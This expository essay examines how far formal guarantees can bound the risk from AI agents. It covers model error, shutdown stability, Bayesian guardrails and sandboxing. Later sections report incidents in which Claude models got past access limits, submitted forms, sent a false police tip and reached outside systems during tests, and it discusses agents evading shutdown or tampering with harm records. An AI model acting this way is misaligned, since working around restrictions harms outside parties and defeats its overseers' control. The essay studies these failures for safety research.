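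One omission from the model invalidates the argument, and it can hide several states. Suppose the modeller overlooked that a file in the scratch folder is a shortcut to the production folder. The model then lacks only one result of one action, but this hides three states. An agent in L can actually reach twelve states instead of nine, and its worst-case probability of deleting the database is 1 instead of 0.

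An open environment, such as the internet or a company's staff, has states and responses that can't be listed in advance, so nobody can check every entry in a model of it, as they could for a thirteen-state server. Any such model will contain errors, and the kind and size of those errors matter.

### Four kinds of error

A model has too few states if it treats two situations as one even though the same action has different results in each. On the server whose disk has room for only twenty backups, for example, the state "backup made" covers both the nineteenth backup and the twentieth, but one more backup is harmless after the nineteenth and destroys the database after the twentieth.

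A model can also have the right states but omit a possible result of a call, such as the backup's misfire once in 100 times. An engineer could guard against this by listing every state as a possible result of every call. Baheri and Wei find that on their grid this would roughly double the radius of the confidence sets. For the file server's backup, with 10,000 logged results and a 1% misfire rate, it would raise the worst plausible risk from 2.4% to 3.5%. The increase seems small, but any call with too few logged results would then count as possibly destructive, and the filter would block many harmless calls. The precaution also covers only states that are in the model, so it would miss any that nobody thought of, such as one in which the backup program has emailed customer records to the wrong address.

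Wrong probabilities are a milder problem as long as the errors are small. But the probabilities are estimated from past logs, and Baheri and Wei's certificate holds only if the environment, the interface and the permissions stay the same. If a software update raised the misfire rate from 1% to 5%, ten backups would have a 40% chance of destroying the database. The worst case estimated from the old logs would have been 22%.

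People who respond to the agent are the hardest part of the environment to model, because their behaviour has no fixed probabilities to estimate. A manager may read a new agent's requests carefully and then, after three months without a mistake, approve everything, so the chance that a dangerous request gets through depends on the agent's whole record. Baheri and Wei exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity. A modeller can instead assume that everyone responds in the worst possible way, but must still list the possible responses.

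### How the error grows with the number of steps

Baheri and Wei calculate what a slightly inadequate set of facts adds to the risk. Take two transcripts that the model treats as the same state, and add up the absolute differences between the probabilities of what happens next. Their η is an upper limit on this total for any two such transcripts. A total difference of η can put at most η/2 more probability on a dangerous result, so a task of T steps adds at most

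Tη/2

to the certified risk. An error of 0.05 adds 0.25 over ten steps. At 40 steps it adds 1, and the bound is empty, because every probability is at most 1.

The formula is somewhat pessimistic, since an agent that has already destroyed the database can't destroy it again. An analyst can get a tighter figure by widening every confidence set by η and rerunning the recursion. The table assumes that the backup never misfires in a very large set of logs, that the delete action is gone, and that the agent starts in the production folder and can rerun the backup at every step.

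| Steps | Added risk by the formula, η = 0.05 | Risk from rerunning the recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 100 | Over 1 | 0.92 |

Either way, long tasks need very accurate models. To keep the added risk over 100 calls below 0.10, η must be at most 0.002. Estimating the outcome probabilities of a single two-outcome call this precisely takes about 1.8 million logged examples for each history being compared. Doubling the length of the task halves the allowed error and quadruples the data needed.

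A small average error isn't enough either, because η has to cover the worst pair of histories. On the server with the nearly full disk, the results after nineteen and after twenty backups differ by 2, the largest possible difference. The added risk is then 1 after a single step, even if only one session in a million gets that far.

### Testing whether the facts are enough

Baheri and Wei offer a test for this kind of error. If the chosen facts describe the state completely, the next state should depend only on the current state and the action. For each state–action pair with enough data, they check whether the next state also depends on the previous state. They then compare the largest difference they find with the largest that chance would usually produce, which they estimate by shuffling the data.

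| Model | Pairs tested | Pairs that failed | Largest difference | Usual limit from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 160 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| File system, all four facts | 15 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| File system, without the confirmation fact | 7 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

In the last row, the fact that records whether the agent has confirmation was deleted, and the test correctly detected that something was missing.

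Passing the test proves much less than failing it. The test can examine only calls that appear often in the logs, so it can't detect a hazard that the logs don't contain. It also looks back only one step. On the server with room for twenty backups, the state before the last backup is "backup made" whether that backup was the tenth or the twentieth, so the test detects no problem.

Considering more of the history leaves fewer examples for testing each pair. When Baheri and Wei considered the previous action as well as the previous state, no pair on the grid had enough examples to test. On the file system without the confirmation fact, the largest difference rose to 0.63, but the number of pairs that failed fell from four to two.

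The measured differences are also too imprecise to serve as η. Taken at face value, the 0.08 for the complete file-system model would add 0.4 over ten steps, eight times the risk budget in that experiment. The 0.14 for the grid would add more than 1 over its sixteen steps. Most of each difference is probably noise, but the test can't establish that. Baheri and Wei conclude that the test can refute a set of facts but never certify one. An engineer who adds a fact after a failed test also needs fresh logs for the certificate, since the old ones influenced the choice of model.

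### When shutdown behaviour survives a change of model

The same problem affects an agent that behaves well in a test and is then deployed in a slightly different environment. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study one kind of good behaviour, not resisting shutdown, in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. Their model is an MDP with a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it enters, such as states where it has switched itself off.

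Their first result concerns agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible score reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that if the MDP changes by a small enough amount, every policy within ε/2 of the best score in the new MDP reaches a safe state in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided the policy doesn't "play dead". They measure the change with a bisimulation metric, which compares how two models behave and works even if one has more states than the other.

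Playing dead means going to a state that closely resembles a safe state but isn't one. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step forever once it has shut down. In a new standby mode, it would earn 1.001 points per step, with a one-in-a-million chance of waking at each step. Standby has almost the same rewards and results as shutdown, but the best policy is now to enter standby and return to it after every awakening, so the agent never shuts down. Making the two states more alike doesn't help as long as standby stays slightly better.

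A small change in the transition probabilities can completely change the agent's best action when two options are nearly tied. It has a limited effect on the worst-case probability of reaching a given set of states. If the next-state probabilities for each state and action change by at most η in total, that worst-case probability changes by at most Tη/2 over T steps. This is a good reason to bound what every policy could do instead of predicting what the best one will do.

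The second result covers language models. Each state is the list of numbers that represents the model's input, and each action is the next token. A small change in the input can change the output probabilities only by a limited amount. Gunter and colleagues use this to limit how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as real inputs drift away from the test inputs. They suggest that operators could use such a result by keeping real inputs similar to the test inputs.

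Neither theorem establishes whether the agent was safe to begin with. The first assumes that the analyst knows the reward function the agent is pursuing, so it doesn't cover an agent that learned a different goal in training. The definition of safety also allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, as long as it shuts down later.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that good enough models of open environments are possible and worth a large effort. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed what they call guaranteed safe AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, summarise its three parts:

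- A world model predicts what actions will lead to. It can consist of many competing hypotheses with a probability for each.
- A safety specification defines which states of the world are unacceptable.
- A verifier checks whether a policy or an action violates the specification.

In the thirteen-state example, the world model is the list of moves, the specification is that R2 is unsafe, and the verifier is the worst-case recursion. The proposal is to build the same three components for systems at least as capable as people, with guarantees that may be probabilistic. Its supporters point to safety-critical engineering, where quantitative guarantees already exist.

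The best argument for attempting this is that the alternative is weak. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a plain-language account of the same work, calls current safety evaluations spot checks, which can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. A guardrail that assesses each proposed action in context doesn't have to anticipate every situation.

Bengio also expects this kind of safety to improve with computing power, whereas most scenarios of AI catastrophe get worse as systems become more capable. With more computation, a learned estimate of each hypothesis's probability can get closer to the correct value without unlimited data, so the bounds could become tighter as AI advances.

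Bengio and colleagues describe it as an open question whether anyone can carry out the proposal, and how. They prove theorems about the verifier and report an experiment on a toy problem. This work is part of a wider effort called Scientist AI, which aims to build a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

### A bound that allows for several models

Bengio and colleagues start by imagining a committee of advisers, each with a different theory of the world that fits the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee follows whichever adviser predicts the highest risk, the true risk can't be higher than that prediction. A vote wouldn't guarantee this, because the adviser with the correct theory could be outvoted.

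Taking every conceivable adviser seriously would forbid everything, so the theorem drops the implausible ones. Each theory starts with a probability, called its prior, and the data raise or lower it. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its current probability is at least α times the total for itself and every theory above it. Then, if

α < δ × (the prior of the true theory),

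the following holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ:

true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

In their proof, Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by the true theory's current probability never rises on average as data arrive. They compare this number to a share price. Nobody can expect to profit from a share whose price doesn't rise on average, so the chance that the price ever goes up twentyfold is at most one in twenty. With δ = 0.05, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that the true theory's probability never falls below a twentieth of its prior. A twentieth of the prior is more than α, so the theory stays on the list, and the highest prediction on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

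In the file server example, suppose three theories are equally probable: the backup never misfires, it misfires once in 100 times, or it misfires once in 10. Let δ be 0.05 and α be 0.016.

| Clean backups so far | Never | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | Highest risk under a theory kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.516 | 0.422 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.621 | 0.376 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

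The guardrail becomes less cautious once the evidence makes the worst theory implausible. Unlike Baheri and Wei's method, this one doesn't require a complete description of each state, because a theory may use the whole history.

But if the server has room for only twenty backups, then after twenty clean backups the guardrail puts the risk of another at 10%, when the true risk is 100%. The theorem doesn't apply here because none of the three theories includes disk space.

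The designer can fix this case by adding a theory that the disk has room for exactly twenty backups. After twenty clean backups, that theory has predicted everything correctly, so it stays on the list and the guardrail blocks the next backup. But the designer doesn't know the disk's capacity in advance. If the list contains a thousand equally probable theories, one for each capacity from one to a thousand, then after every clean backup some remaining theory predicts that the next one will cause the disaster. The guardrail then blocks every backup, even on a server with plenty of space.

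The bound is invalid if the list is too short, but a list that is too long can make the agent too cautious to be useful. Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

Their experiment shows the same tension. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps. It knew some features of each option but had to learn which features produced reward, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, though it sometimes had more explosions and less reward. The experiment is consistent with the theorem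 but doesn't show that the cautious method is better in practice.

The experiment also shows how risk accumulates over steps. Bengio and colleagues included a guardrail that was given the true theory. When it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%, the agent still died often, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each cause an explosion 93% of the time. Their theorem bounds the harm from one action in one context, so a long task needs a much lower threshold for each step.

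### The true theory has to be among those considered

The theorem assumes that the true theory has a prior above zero, so the correct description of the world must be among the theories considered. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on an online forum, argues that nobody can check this independently. Verifying it for a system working across open-ended domains would require showing that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm could occur, which is most of the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. The critique describes Bengio and colleagues as open about the assumption and regards their theorem as a real advance.

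The charge of circularity seems to hold only for an open environment. A company that builds a file server can read the server's code and limit what each command does, so it has evidence about the model that doesn't come from the safety argument. Nobody has comparable evidence about everything a person might do after reading an agent's email.

The critique also claims that no approximate version of the guarantee holds if the assumption fails. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by showing that if the true theory isn't on the list and the data are independent samples, belief still converges on the closest theories, which are those that predict the data best on average. But they don't extend the harm bound to this case, and a theory that predicts best on average can still badly underestimate a particular risk. Suppose the list contains only theories with a fixed misfire rate, and the data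 come from many servers that each have room for twenty backups. The 21st backup on each server destroys a database, so the closest theory puts the risk of every backup at 1 in 21, or 4.8%, which is too high for the first twenty and far too low for the 21st.

Bengio and colleagues' other response is to stop requiring a complete theory. People facing a dangerous decision consider partial accounts of what could go wrong, and a guardrail might do the same. For example, an account of how a disk could fill up doesn't require a theory of the rest of the server. Bounds based on such accounts would remove the need for a single model that is right about everything, but Bengio and colleagues list them as future work. Someone would still have to show that the accounts include the one that matters.

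Defining harm raises a further difficulty. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when someone records harm will agree as long as the records are accurate. If an agent interfered with the records, the second theory would appear more accurate. Bengio and colleagues propose keeping both theories under consideration and counting interference with the records as harm, so that the guardrail acts to prevent the first instance.

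### Physical systems and people

Physical and social environments are hard to model for different reasons. The physical laws governing a car or a drone are well known, but small errors can grow quickly. If an error in position doubles every second, an error of one millimetre grows to about a kilometre in twenty seconds. Collecting more data of the same quality cannot stop this growth.

A supporter of formal guarantees can reply that a bound only has to include whatever future state occurs, without predicting which one it will be. For example, a proof that a server's database survives doesn't depend on tomorrow's weather. This reply works when the unsafe set is far from anything the uncertainty could affect. When the unsafe set is close, an over-approximation that grows with the uncertainty soon includes unsafe states, as it did in the spacecraft docking benchmark.

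We lack laws that predict how people will respond to an agent. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that the same reply can support one person and harm another. For example, generic advice about staying calm could make an anxious patient in a clinic's waiting room feel dismissed. Harm may also build up gradually over messages that are each acceptable, so a list of forbidden messages wouldn't catch it. People also disagree about what is safe, so there may be no single correct set of unsafe states.

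More computing power could help with the first two difficulties if it leads to better predictions of how people react, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement about what to forbid. People also change their behaviour once they know about a guardrail, so a model fitted before the guardrail was installed may be wrong afterwards.

### Test environments that weren't closed

A test environment may be open even when its designers believe it is closed. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites and servers during evaluations and internal work. Some models submitted sensitive forms that they shouldn't have, and others got past access limits. US federal, state and local government agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal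 and notified each agency.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how a Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages at the time. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned about it from Anthropic more than eleven weeks later. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

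The difficulty here for a reachability bound is that both the unsafe set and the model are incomplete. A designer listing the bad outcomes of a web-browsing exercise would probably not have thought of a false police tip. And once the task allows any page on the web, the designer cannot list everything a form might do.

In an earlier group of incidents, the boundary itself failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Even a valid proof that a model in this simulation couldn't reach any outside system might not have described the machine on which the model was running.

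Finding such a mistake afterwards takes a lot of work. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic identified the fourth incident, from January 2026, only after finding that set in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

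Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which the internet connection was intentional. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The intended scope was only an expectation about how the model would behave, so it didn't limit what the model could reach.

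These cases suggest that the boundary of a test environment is an assumption that somebody should check independently, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside before the agent starts. They don't refute reachability analysis, because none of the evaluations relied on a proof and the models were often doing what a worst-case calculation would have allowed for.

### Making the environment fit the model

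An engineer can make the agent's environment smaller instead of trying to model an open one better. This involves isolating the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it works on copies, and restricting its interface so that each tool does one well-understood thing. The model can then be accurate because the engineer built the environment to match it.

For the disk with room for twenty backups, the engineer can change the backup tool instead of adding free space to the model. If the tool refuses to run when the disk is nearly full and never deletes old files, the model doesn't need to distinguish the nineteenth backup from the twentieth, and "backup made" is an adequate state again. Similarly, the engineer can deal with the shortcut in the scratch folder by running the agent under an account without access to the production folder.

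An interface can also handle some unforeseen results by halting the agent whenever a call returns something that isn't on the engineer's list. This fails if the unlisted result is the disaster, since halting won't restore a deleted database. But recording unlisted results would at least measure how complete the list is. If 30,000 calls produced none, the 95% upper limit on their rate would be one in 10,000, or at most a 1% chance of one occurring in a task of 100 calls. Like any evidence from past use, this estimate applies only to agents that choose their calls in roughly the same way as those recorded.

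Isolation has a fairly good record where people set it up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of transcripts from recent evaluations in the company's own sandbox found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to outside resources. Models did exploit errors people had made in configuring the sandbox, but they didn't compromise any outside system. Anthropic has also added a classifier that blocks a call, ends the task and alerts a person if a model seems to be trying to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. Because a classifier can miss such cases, it adds a second layer of protection but doesn't prove that the sandbox will contain a model.

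Isolation can prevent an agent from doing useful work. On the file server, keeping the agent out of the production folder removes all risk to the database, but then it can't make backups. A separate program could make them at the agent's request, but this would add some delay and extra code that somebody has to verify. For a narrow job like this, the loss is small. An agent that has to research a market, negotiate with suppliers or fix a fault in unfamiliar software needs the access that isolation removes. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the general choice as one between broad guardrails with weak enforcement and narrow guardrails with strong enforcement.

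Isolation also makes tests less informative. After the October report, Anthropic suspended live web access in all its internal evaluations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. Both decisions protect outsiders, but developers will keep selling agents that use the live web, and evaluations on imitation websites will provide weaker evidence about how those agents behave there. The standby example suggests that even a close imitation may not be enough, because a very small difference can change how an agent acts.

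A sandbox also doesn't control what people do with an agent's work. An agent confined to the scratch folder can write a script that deletes the database, and an administrator who trusts the agent may run the script in production. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a similar point about Scientist AI, whose designers argue that it is safe partly because it only makes predictions. Anybody can attach software that acts on those predictions, and no theorem about the system's training can prevent that. Keeping the environment narrow therefore depends on people as well as software. They have to check the agent's output before using it and refuse requests for extra permissions meant to speed up the work.
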